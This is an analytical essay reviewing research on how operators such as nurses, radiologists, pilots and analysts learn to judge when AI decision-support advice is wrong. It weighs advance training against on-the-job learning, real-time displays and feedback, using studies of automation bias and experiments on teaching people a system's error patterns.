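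The total number of right answers can be misleading here. Alerts that are right 60% of the time are unusually accurate. Suppose only 10 of the 50 alerts had been right, which is close to the share in COMPOSER's earlier testing, and the nurses had switched and refused at the same rates. The untrained nurse would have got 24 right and the warned nurse 33, so the warning would seem to have worked. But the warned nurse would be no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones, and she would miss five patients with sepsis instead of two.

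Experimenters have found similar trade-offs when they changed what people saw on the screen rather than what they had learned beforehand. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with AI support. Explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at refusing wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice, much like the warned nurse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports the opposite for explanations that included examples. People who saw them correctly switched to the AI's advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered, but correctly refused it less often than people who saw no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with ranges of roughly 0% to 33% for switching and 1% to 25% for refusing.

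An overall score can also rise without a clear improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%), and the paper warns against treating the gain as evidence of that ability.

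Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two problems. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the person's first answer and the system's. They also calculate how well this decision-maker could do if required to follow the system exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the ideal decision-maker's two scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom. The rest of the person's shortfall is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

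If the ideal always knows the answer, it gets all 50 alerts right. The untrained nurse follows 36 alerts, which allows at most 44 right answers, so she loses 6 right answers by following too many and another 12 by following the wrong ones. The warned nurse follows 21, which allows at most 41, and loses 9 by following too few and 12 by choosing badly. The third nurse follows 30, the ideal number, and loses only 10, all by choosing badly.

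Following fewer alerts, as the third nurse did, would help the untrained nurse only if she knew which ones to drop. If she dropped 6 of her 36 at random, about 4 of them would be correct alerts, and she would fall from 32 right answers to 30.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal's team had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the advice more often than the ideal. But the reliance loss was very small, and most of the shortfall came from following the advice on the wrong questions. Training might recover only part of this loss, because the ideal may depend on knowledge that no participant could have acquired. Even so, the result is a reason to use training time to teach operators where a system fails instead of giving them general warnings.

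### How far studies agree

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older one that compares the system's advice with the final decision but leaves out the person's initial judgment. The other two assessed whether the system's influence on people was helpful or harmful. Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can rise or fall solely because people are more or less sceptical of the advice.

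Researchers can also use the same name for different measures. The untrained nurse followed 12 of the 20 false alerts, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as a share of all initial disagreements, which makes the nurse's rate 12 out of 50, or 24%. Anyone who compares training studies has to check the denominator of each percentage.

Participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven experiments used a simulated system, so the measures have had little testing on professionals doing their own work. The review also found that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance changes over time, which they would need to study to compare advance training with on-the-job learning.

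The two-step procedure is hard to use on a ward. If an alert appears as the nurse opens the chart, she sees it before she has formed her own view. A hospital would have to calculate its ratios from tests on old records, and each test would need many cases. If a nurse disagrees with the software on a quarter of cases, a 20-case test produces about five disagreements, and a test would need about 200 cases to produce 50.

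A nurse's first answers may not stay independent of the system either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI tool, and realised that repeated use could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. If the nurse has learned to answer as the software does, she will agree with it more often from the start, and those agreements don't count towards either ratio.

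### Hard cases

Calculating either ratio requires knowing the right answer. A hospital can look up what happened to a patient with suspected sepsis, but early antibiotics may stop the patient from ever meeting the written definition of sepsis, so a useful alert would count as false. Some decisions, such as those in child-welfare work, may have no clear right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes the same about personal and moral advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output, such as text from a language model, often has no fixed right answer either.

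An organisation could instead use the judgement of experienced staff as its standard, but it would then be measuring agreement with those staff. If they share a blind spot, an operator who was right to follow the system would lose marks.

Reliance is also hard to measure when the operator and the system make the same error. Suppose the nurse and the software both mistake a flare-up of lung disease for sepsis. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, while the older approach counts them as over-reliance, even though the nurse would have made the same mistake without the software. Neither approach is satisfactory. Shared errors can easily go unnoticed, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research suggesting that people look less closely at an AI system's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Training nurses to re-examine these patients could prevent harm without changing either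 ratio, so a study should also report the number of shared errors.

The ratios can also give sensible behaviour a low score when the system is much more accurate than the operator. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example from earlier research in which automation is right 99% of the time and a person is right 50% of the time. If she follows the automation in 100 cases, she gets 99 right. But if her own first answer was correct in the one case the automation got wrong, her relative self-reliance is 0, the worst possible score.

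Her reliance seems appropriate. If the system's errors are random, she will do worse by trying to spot them. If they follow a pattern, she might catch the one error, but wrongly rejecting a single correct recommendation would cancel the gain. Guo and colleagues found a less extreme case in an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, where the system outperformed participants so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their opinions. Training for such a system should probably teach operators to follow its recommendations, and someone else should keep checking its record.

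Missed events are even harder to measure, because when a patient has sepsis and no alert appears, the nurse has no recommendation to accept or refuse. Lee and See describe Meyer's distinction between systems that signal when something is wrong and systems that signal when all is well. A sepsis alert is the first kind, but a nurse can easily treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

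A tester could count the absence of an alert as advice that the patient doesn't have sepsis. If the patient did have it, a nurse who suspected sepsis and telephoned the physician would have made a correct refusal. But testing this would take many records. In the earlier example of a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, 2 of the 933 patients with no alert had it, so a realistic set of records with 20 missed cases would include more than 9,000 patients with no alert. A shorter test would need a far higher share of missed cases than nurses meet at work, and they would probably notice and check more carefully than usual.

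The test would also have to resemble the nurse's working conditions. Lee and See report that people caught almost all of an automated system's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but caught fewer when they had other tasks at the same time. A nurse who catches every case the software misses in a quiet training room may still overlook a similar case on a busy shift.

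## What operators can and cannot learn during fast-paced work

According to Premise 2, fast-paced work gives an operator little chance to find out what a recommendation is based on. She might have no attention to spare while she is deciding. Even with full attention, she might learn little, because she seldom finds out which recommendations were wrong. This shortage of feedback is probably the bigger obstacle, although researchers have mostly argued about attention.

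### Miller's argument about attention

In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) made a case for displaced transparency. He started from the premise that organisations usually introduce automation so that one person can do more in the time available. He argued that people therefore cannot be aware of everything the automation is doing and why, because keeping up with it would use the effort it was meant to save.

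When operators pay attention to the system, they have less attention for everything else. If a nurse spends 30 seconds reading why a score rose, she has 30 seconds less for the patient. This hardly matters on a quiet night, but organisations often bring in automation to help with the busiest periods, so explanations tend to arrive when operators have the least time to read them. Sometimes an explanation cannot arrive at all, for example when an enemy is jamming an unmanned aircraft's radio link.

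Miller accepts that people generally perform better in experiments when a display shows what the automation is doing, and he does not conclude that operators should do without this information. Under displaced transparency, an instructor can teach a system's purpose, limitations and past error rate months in advance, and the reasons for a particular decision can often wait until a debriefing.

People under stress may take in little of what a display shows. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Sperry (1995) recounts in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* that an officer told the captain the plane was descending and gaining speed, as if to attack. He had not checked this, and a read-out on the console in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Adding more information to that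 console might not have helped him, although a designer could argue that the altitude should have been harder to miss.

### What a plan can supply in advance

Miller uses an imaginary reconnaissance flight to show how much people can know without communicating during the flight. A supervisor and a subordinate, which could be an unmanned aircraft, agree on a plan. The aircraft will spend an hour flying to the search area and another hour searching. If it has found a target by then, it will watch the target for an hour. Otherwise it will leave.

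In Miller's example, the supervisor has received no messages from the aircraft 45 minutes after the start. She still knows roughly where it is, why it is going there and that it should begin searching in 15 minutes. If it reports after two hours that it is monitoring, she can infer that it found a target. If a fuel leak makes monitoring impossible, a short message is enough to change the plan because the supervisor and the aircraft both have the original. Miller admits that the supervisor's picture could be wrong if something unexpected happens and no message gets through.

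The supervisor can see from the plan what the aircraft will do, but not whether the object it found is really a target. Similarly, the sepsis nurse needs to judge whether the software's alert is right about a particular patient, and doesn't need to predict what the software will do next.

An instructor can explain in advance how the system works, but not individual recommendations the software has yet to make. Even a well-trained nurse therefore has to find some things out during her shift. For example, she may have learned that Epic's newer model is unreliable until a blood count comes back, but she still has to check whether her patient's count is back.

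### Evidence from naval teams

Miller also draws on research showing that high-performing human teams in dangerous work often communicate less than weaker ones. He thinks this is partly because their members learned beforehand how the others think and what they need.

Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, taught teams to switch under stress from explicit coordination, in which members ask one another for information, to implicit coordination, in which they anticipate what a colleague needs and send it without being asked. The trained teams improved on their own earlier performance and did better than a control group.

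The procedure closely resembles one from TACT, an experiment that Entin's company, Alphatech, ran for a US Navy research programme. According to *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996), 60 officers worked in teams of five on a simulation of a warship's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks and identifies nearby aircraft and ships.

*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes six of the teams. Each played a calmer scenario and a more stressful one both before and after the training session. Two control teams learned nothing relevant in between. The other four learned to recognise and adapt to signs of stress, watched videos of good and bad teamwork, and practised on the simulator. In two of those four, the leader also had to give a situation report every three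 minutes, which the members learned to use. Trained observers rated all the teams' performance and teamwork.

Serfaty reports that the training helped most under high stress, as Miller's argument requires. Green also found that the training changed performance, but his analysis of the six teams gave no conclusive evidence that stress level mattered. With two teams in each condition, only a large effect would have shown up.

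These results support the idea that people who prepare together need to exchange less information when they are busy. Applying them to decision-support software requires a further inference, because the officers were learning about their colleagues, not about when a computer's recommendation tends to be wrong.

The situation reports also complicate the lesson because they gave people information during the work, although they were brief and the team members already knew how to use them. An earlier experiment in the same series suggests that even such reports have risks. According to Sperry, giving the team the leader's current assessment reduced explicit coordination and did not change how heavy the workload felt, but it increased errors.

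### The case for real-time displays

Miller's opponents want more information on the screen, because lessons learned in advance go out of date as a system changes.

The National Academies committee reported both views and took a position between them. It distinguishes *display transparency*, which is real-time information about what a system is doing, from explanations, which give the reasons for an output afterward. In fast military operations, the committee expects people to base their decisions mainly on the display. Explanations would mainly improve their mental models for later decisions, but could help with the current decision if there is time to read them first.

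The committee thus agrees with Miller that long explanations belong outside busy moments, but it relies less on training than he does. It expects operators' mental models to have gaps whatever the instructors do, because systems change and training time may be short, and it wants better displays to make up for them. It did not settle which information people should get at which time, and called for research on that question for different kinds of operation.

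The evidence is mixed on whether reading a display adds as much to operators' workload as Miller fears. The committee cites a study in which information about uncertainty increased workload, but also several in which people did not report a higher workload when the display showed more. Miller replies that experimenters have seldom studied overloaded people doing time-critical work, and have measured workload with coarse questionnaires. This criticism is reasonable, but it also means that his own claim about overloaded operators is still largely conjecture.

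The objection about outdated lessons depends on how a system changes. If a hospital's sepsis model stays the same between versions, an instructor can teach its error patterns and revise the lesson when a new version arrives. If the model adjusts itself every week, its error patterns may not last long enough to teach. The committee adds that developers can also update ordinary software remotely with little notice to the operator, and that a system may be used in conditions unlike those it was developed for.

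But a display doesn't necessarily solve these problems either. The committee notes that an AI system may be unable to detect when it is near the limits of its abilities, in which case it cannot display a warning. An operator relying on an outdated lesson would then see no sign of trouble and would depend on someone else checking the system's record.

### How slowly the work reveals errors

Even an operator with attention to spare can't learn an error pattern on the job unless she finds out which recommendations were wrong.

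An operator may not learn whether a recommendation was correct until days later, when she has forgotten the case or it has passed to someone else. If she rejects the recommendation, she may never find out. A loan officer who turns down an applicant the software favoured, for example, will not see whether he would have repaid. This makes algorithm aversion hard to unlearn on the job, because an operator who keeps rejecting one kind of correct advice does not see the outcomes that would have changed her mind.

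Military operators may not find out whether advice was right even when they follow it. The TACT scenarios often didn't reveal whether an approaching aircraft had been hostile, and the teams got no feedback on the consequences of their actions. Green explains that this was thought to make the exercise more realistic, since many real encounters end without anyone learning the other side's intentions.

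Errors are also rare in a good system. Take an image analyst who receives 50 recommendations a shift and later learns the truth about a fifth of them. In 0.2% of cases, the software makes one particular type of error, such as labelling a fuel truck as a missile launcher. The number of confirmed examples she can expect per shift is

50 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.02,

or one in about 50 shifts. The software makes the error roughly once every ten shifts, but she doesn't hear about four out of five.

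Fifty shifts is only an average. If the errors occur at random, about 37% of analysts will not have had a confirmed example by then, and about 5% will still have none after 150 shifts. One example is not enough to reveal a pattern, and collecting ten would take about 500 shifts, or more than two years of full-time work.

An instructor with a collection of past errors can show the analyst ten in an hour. She might spend three minutes on each of 20 images, ten with the error and ten that look similar but are labeled correctly. The instructor would have to tell her that the error occurs only once in 500 cases at work. Otherwise, she could conclude that the software gets half of all trucks wrong and reject many correct labels.

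The result depends heavily on how common the error is and how much feedback the analyst gets. The table shows the average number of shifts before one confirmed example, still with 50 recommendations a shift:

| How often the error occurs | Feedback on a fifth of cases | Feedback on every case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 50 | 5 shifts | 1 shift |
| 1 case in 500 | 50 shifts | 10 shifts |
| 1 case in 5,000 | 500 shifts | 100 shifts |

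Premise 2 is therefore weak for common errors. An analyst would probably notice within a few weeks that the software often confuses two types of vehicle, even with patchy feedback. The clinicians who said they came to understand TREWS by watching it with different patients may have learned about common errors like this. The premise is much stronger for rare errors, but these do less harm in total unless each one is serious. An hour of training on a mistake that happens once in 5,000 cases is worthwhile if the mistake could kill someone, but not if an operator can fix it by retyping a label.

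The sum also assumes that operators get feedback on a random sample of cases. In practice, they are more likely to hear about a case when something went badly wrong. An analyst who is told about every serious error but few of the correct recommendations could easily conclude that the software is much worse than it is, and more feedback of that kind would not improve her mental model.

Someone also has to collect the instructor's ten examples. Together, forty analysts with the same workload would produce ten confirmed examples in 12 or 13 shifts each, although most of them would not have seen one. An organisation can therefore learn things from ordinary work that its individual operators can't, provided somebody gathers the errors in one place. Before the first day of use it has no record of its own, so it needs the developer's test results or a trial run on its own cases.

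### When the first recommendations are all correct

A new operator's early experience of a good system will usually be reassuring. If the system is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that the first ten recommendations she sees will all be correct. She might reasonably decide that checking them is a waste of time.

An experiment on breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) began with exactly this kind of run. Twenty-seven radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms, using a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. With each image came a suggested category from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the following 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended very strongly on the suggestion:

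| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was correct. The very experienced radiologists had no more practice with this system than the beginners did, so their skill at reading mammograms presumably protected them. They still got fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions right.

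Starting with ten correct suggestions may have made the radiologists more likely to accept wrong ones later, but the study cannot confirm this because all 27 saw the same ten. A test would need a second group that saw some errors among the first ten suggestions. If that group then resisted wrong suggestions better, there would be a good case for showing operators errors before their first real shift.

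*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Its nine main studies include an automation-bias experiment in mammography. The review concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

The same review describes a study suggesting that people can also lose skills on the job. After doctors began routinely using AI in colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel), the share of their examinations without AI that found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so some other change between them may have caused the fall. But if the AI did cause it, months of experience with a system could weaken the independent judgement operators need to catch its errors.

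### Pilots who learned cockpit automation in service

Studying airline pilots can show the effects of longer experience, because they spend years with the same equipment. In the early 1990s, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots used the flight management system, a computer that helps to plan and fly the route and has many operating modes. The pilots had some ground training and then learned more about the system on ordinary flights.

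The pilots became proficient at standard tasks but still had gaps in their understanding of how the modes worked and interacted. They also lost track of what the system was doing in some situations, mostly unusual ones that left little time to think. Sarter and Woods later found that Airbus A320 pilots were surprised in similar ways.

This is roughly what the feedback sum predicts. A pilot uses the common modes on every flight and quickly finds out when he has misunderstood one, but he may go years without meeting a rare combination of modes. The first time could be during an emergency.

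However, these pilots had been trained beforehand, and their training had not closed the gaps either, so they are not a clean example of on-the-job learning. Sarter and Woods partly blamed displays that made the system's behaviour hard to follow, which is closer to the National Academies committee's diagnosis than to Miller's. The flight management system also controls the aircraft instead of making recommendations to the pilot, so it is only partly comparable to a sepsis alert.

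### Time pressure and difficult tasks

If hurried people simply accept what the software recommends, they will learn little about when it is wrong. A 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes people accept recommendations this way. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images with AI advice.

The advice improved the experts' performance overall. But wrong advice sometimes led them to abandon a correct initial estimate, and Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of this automation bias at 7%. Time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe, though not more frequent, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice and their estimates got worse.

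This modestly supports Miller's concern. The experiment was small and took place online, where a deadline has none of the consequences it has in an emergency department. It also measured only decisions, so it does not show whether the hurried experts would have learned less about the system over time.

The difficulty of a task might matter as much as the time available. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks of increasing complexity. Some used a dashboard of charts and tables, and the others put questions to an assistant built on a language model. The assistant made the work feel less demanding overall and sped up the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate.

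Figliè and colleagues did not vary time pressure, and they asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the tool later but did not observe whether they did. Their findings are still relevant to the first step of Miller's argument. A tool may save a lot of attention on easy work but very little on hard work, which would leave the operator least able to study the tool when she most needs to. However, Figliè and colleagues also concluded that complex decisions still benefit from a display that stays in view and lets people inspect the data, so the experiment gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

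### Designing support so that there is less to learn

Designers could build systems that operators need to know less about, instead of teaching operators more. Zhang, Feger and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when their flight could not reach its destination.

One version of their software recommended up to three airports, but only when an emergency occurred. Another made no recommendations and instead used yellow and red highlights throughout the flight to mark possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. A third version provided the highlights and also recommended airports in an emergency, and a fourth had no AI.

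Pilots with the continuous highlights thought more about matters beyond the system's limits. They also decided faster when they had both highlights and recommendations. Zhang and colleagues argue that a recommendation makes people work backwards from a conclusion to see if it fits the facts, whereas the highlights let them work forwards from the facts to their own decision. A pilot can compare a highlight about a wet runway with the weather report without knowing how the software ranks airports.

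This design partly resembles displaced transparency because the pilot takes in most of the information during normal flight, before the emergency, when he has attention to spare. This suits pilots well because they already spend quiet parts of a flight thinking about where they could land. Nurses in a crowded emergency department may not have a similar quiet period.

A simpler change is to hide the recommendation until the operator has made a first decision. She would then notice every disagreement with the software, and could learn from those whose outcomes she later discovered. Zhang and colleagues report that measures like this make people think but that users find them unpleasant. The operator also gets no help while making that first decision, which could be a serious drawback if the patient is deteriorating.

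Operators still need some training after the software is redesigned. Pilots need to know which problems it checks for, because otherwise they might assume that an airport with no highlights is safe. The nurse could make the same mistake when she sees no alert.

Zhang and colleagues describe other researchers' proposal for sepsis software that gives a risk score and also suggests laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty about the patient. A hospital could go further and display "no blood count yet" beside any low score that lacks one. The nurse would no longer have to remember this limitation from a training session six months earlier. But the software can only point out gaps it can detect. It cannot flag an unrecorded dose of paracetamol, so the nurse still has to learn to ask about that.

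## Experiments on teaching operators one system before they use it

Even with better software, the nurse has to learn some things before her first shift with it. Premise 3 is that training can teach her these things, and Premise 4 is that she will then act differently. Experimenters can test both premises by training one group, leaving another untrained, and giving both the same cases. They have tried lessons on where a system's advice goes wrong, practice sessions in which the system fails, and plain statements of its limits, and the results differ a lot.

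### Lessons on where people misuse a system's advice

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that automatically finds error patterns and builds lessons from them. In the main experiment, people judged whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. An object-detection model also gave an answer, with a confidence score and a box around any light it had found.

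The method has five steps:

1. *Record what people do without lessons.* Twenty-five people judged images alone and then with the AI. This gave the researchers people's unaided answers, and showed them when people chose to use the AI's answer.
2. *Work out the better choice for each image.* Using the AI's answer is better if the AI was right and the unaided person was wrong. Otherwise the person might as well ignore it.
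3. *Find groups of similar images.* Another model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. A program then searches for groups in which one choice is usually better and people's habits cost them right answers.
4. *Describe each group in words.* A language model reads captions of 15 images from the group and five from outside it, and writes a description. The program looks for an outside image that fits the description well and an inside image that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to deal with both. One description began as a highway at night in various weathers. After two corrections, it also mentioned that the road was uncongested.
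5. *Turn each group into a lesson.* The trainee judges one image with the AI's answer in view and learns whether each of them was right. The trainee then reads the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI on such images, and how accurate people and the AI are on them. Trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The third step looks for cases where a lesson would improve people's answers, not just for the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI is right on 90 out of 100 images of quiet highways at night, and people who mostly ignore it there get 74 right. A rule to use the AI on these images could gain 16 right answers. On 100 images of another kind, the AI is right on only 60, but people already ignore it and get 80 right. The AI makes more mistakes on the second kind, but a lesson about them would gain nothing. A hospital could similarly save training time by leaving out AI errors that its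 nurses already catch.

Fifty people took part in each arm of the experiment, and each judged 20 images per condition. Everyone first read a card about the AI, whether or not they then took the lessons. The card described the AI's inputs, outputs and training images, and gave its accuracy overall and on some kinds of image. For example, the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four.

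| | Images judged correctly | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| Practice with feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Full lessons and prompts during the task | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| Prompts only | 81.4% | 8.7 |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons, or about one more image in 20 judged correctly. The difference is barely statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

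The gain probably came from better choices about when to use the AI. People accepted its answer more often after the lessons (on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5%), but that alone could not explain the gain, because the AI and the unaided people were both right about 79% of the time. Anyone who followed the AI at random would also be right about 79% of the time, however often they followed it. The trained group did better than that. In the terms used earlier for the three nurses, the lessons seem to have improved discernment and not just reduced scepticism.

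It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. People in one arm got practice and feedback on examples found by an older search method, but no description of the group each example belonged to. They got 80.4% right, which was not significantly better than people who had no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the full lessons beat practice with feedback by only 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance in arms of this size. Judging by how much individual scores varied, a trial would need about 300 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

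An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gives a better reason to put the pattern into words. They showed people examples from each group and asked them to describe what the examples had in common. Only half of the participants got the descriptions right. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards, though they may have been more able to begin with. The other half had clearly not learned the pattern from the examples.

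The prompts presented the same rules on the screen. When an image belonged to one of the groups, they showed the group's description and the advice to use or ignore the AI. People who had taken the lessons were no more accurate with the prompts and spent 1.7 seconds longer on each image. This fits Miller's view that information on the screen slows people down, and it suggests that a hospital with good lessons needn't also display the rules. People who had only the prompts got 81.4% right, which is too close to the 82.6% for lessons to show that either method works better.

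### Why the same lessons failed on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model that gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. This time the lessons had no effect. People got 74.4% of questions right with them and 75.0% without. People who saw only the prompts got 69.8% right and took six seconds longer per question, although the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction.

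The researchers suggest that people needed lessons less here. The language model was right on 73% of questions and people alone on only 53%, a much wider gap than with the traffic lights. Its explanations also often included a warning that it couldn't answer the question.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated three other possible causes: the model's errors might have followed no pattern worth teaching, the search might have missed the pattern, or the final test might not have measured what people learned.

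To look for a pattern, they sorted the questions by subject and calculated two figures for each group. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the earlier ward example, 49 of 67 sepsis alerts were false, and 19 of those were for flare-ups of lung disease, where only one alert was right. Flare-ups therefore have coverage of 19/49, or 39%, and an error ratio of 19.

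Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three. Two of the health subjects met this threshold, together covering 37% of the model's errors on health questions. All five mathematics subjects met it. Patterns did exist, but the mathematics pattern supports only a general warning to be careful with mathematics, which doesn't help someone decide which mathematical answers to doubt.

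As Stringham and colleagues say, the right threshold depends on the work. On the ward, even the alerts for patients without lung disease were wrong 30 times and right 17 times, an error ratio of about 1.8. At a threshold of 0.5, every kind of alert would count as a failure pattern, and the nurse would not learn which kinds to doubt most.

A model with a high error ratio can still be more accurate than the person using it, so a high ratio also isn't enough reason to ignore the model. Stringham and colleagues give "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable" as an example of a guideline that trainers might derive from a failure pattern. Suppose a trainee faces 90 such questions and the model gets 60 right, which is exactly at the threshold. A trainee who follows the guideline and gets 53% right, like the people in the exam experiment, would answer about 48 correctly, 12 fewer than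 the model. The method of Mozannar and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the AI with the people who use it.

The failure more likely came from the search for error patterns. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover patterns they already knew about, with mixed results. Giving a newer language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close for some sets of questions, but the method that had supplied the original lessons did not. If those lessons described the wrong questions, their failure is weak evidence about whether teaching people properly measured error patterns works.

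The final test may also have hidden some learning. A person who knows that the model is bad at algebra can still get the question wrong if he is bad at algebra himself. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict whether the model would succeed or fail on each question, and lessons on failure patterns improved these predictions. This supports Premise 3, that training can convey an error pattern, but gives weaker support to Premise 4, since predicting an error doesn't correct it. The prediction is more useful to someone who has another way to find the answer. A nurse who doubts an alert can repeat a test or ask a physician, whereas the people in the exam experiment had nobody to ask.

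There may be less to teach operators about better models. Stringham and colleagues also examined 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one needs. Five skills met their threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and covered 38% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, only one skill met the threshold, and it covered 11% of errors. A short lesson could deal with that skill but would not address the other 89%. Both models are now old, and a trainer would need to repeat the count for whatever model the operators use.

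Unlike object detectors, language models can also argue for their answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of the answer itself. In it, 420 psychology students began with four questions on which an assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for a wrong one every time. On a final question, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Some students exchanged messages with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint naming its answer.

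A trainer could use the same arrangement to find out whether operators who resist a bare recommendation still give in during a conversation. But an assistant that is always right or always wrong has no error pattern, so students could learn whether to trust it in general but not when to trust it, which is what the nurse needs to learn about her software.

### Letting trainees meet failures

An instructor can let trainees experience a system's failures instead of describing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this with a simple warning. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow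 rates and other readings, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two side tasks to keep up with.

All the students learned to find faults by hand on the first day. On the second day, they practised with the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the rest, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenters told these students after each practice run how well they had detected faults.

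The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

Students who had seen the aid miss faults during training looked at about 19 readings a minute while it was silent, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned. The first time the aid missed a fault after training, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail. Each group had only about a dozen people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

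The difference had disappeared by the second missed fault, which 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two failures in practice.

This is good evidence for learning on the job as well as for training. The warned students learned quickly, but most of them only after missing a fault. Advance training kept most of the other group from making that mistake. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how serious the first mistake is and whether the operator would find out about it. In the simulation, students could see when they had missed a fault because it pushed a reading beyond its limits. The nurse seldom gets that kind of feedback, so she might keep making the same mistake.

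Practice with missed faults did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid recommended the wrong repair, 74% of students carried it out, with almost no difference between the groups. The students apparently learned that the alarm could fail but still trusted the diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory with the opposite arrangement, in which the aid gave trainees wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning. But they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent, so they learned to monitor only the function that had failed during practice.

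A later experiment with 45 people suggests that practice with one kind of failure could leave operators badly prepared for another. Each trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them, then took a three-hour test a week later. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

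So for the sepsis nurse, a practice session in which the software's only errors were false alarms would be incomplete. She might leave ready to question an alert but still assume that a patient without one is fine. Her instructor would also need to include some patients whose sepsis the software missed.

### Checking more and still following the wrong advice

People who check more make fewer mistakes, to some extent. In the spacecraft experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But the students chose how much to check, and the careful ones may also have understood the system better, so training everybody to check more might not close the whole gap.

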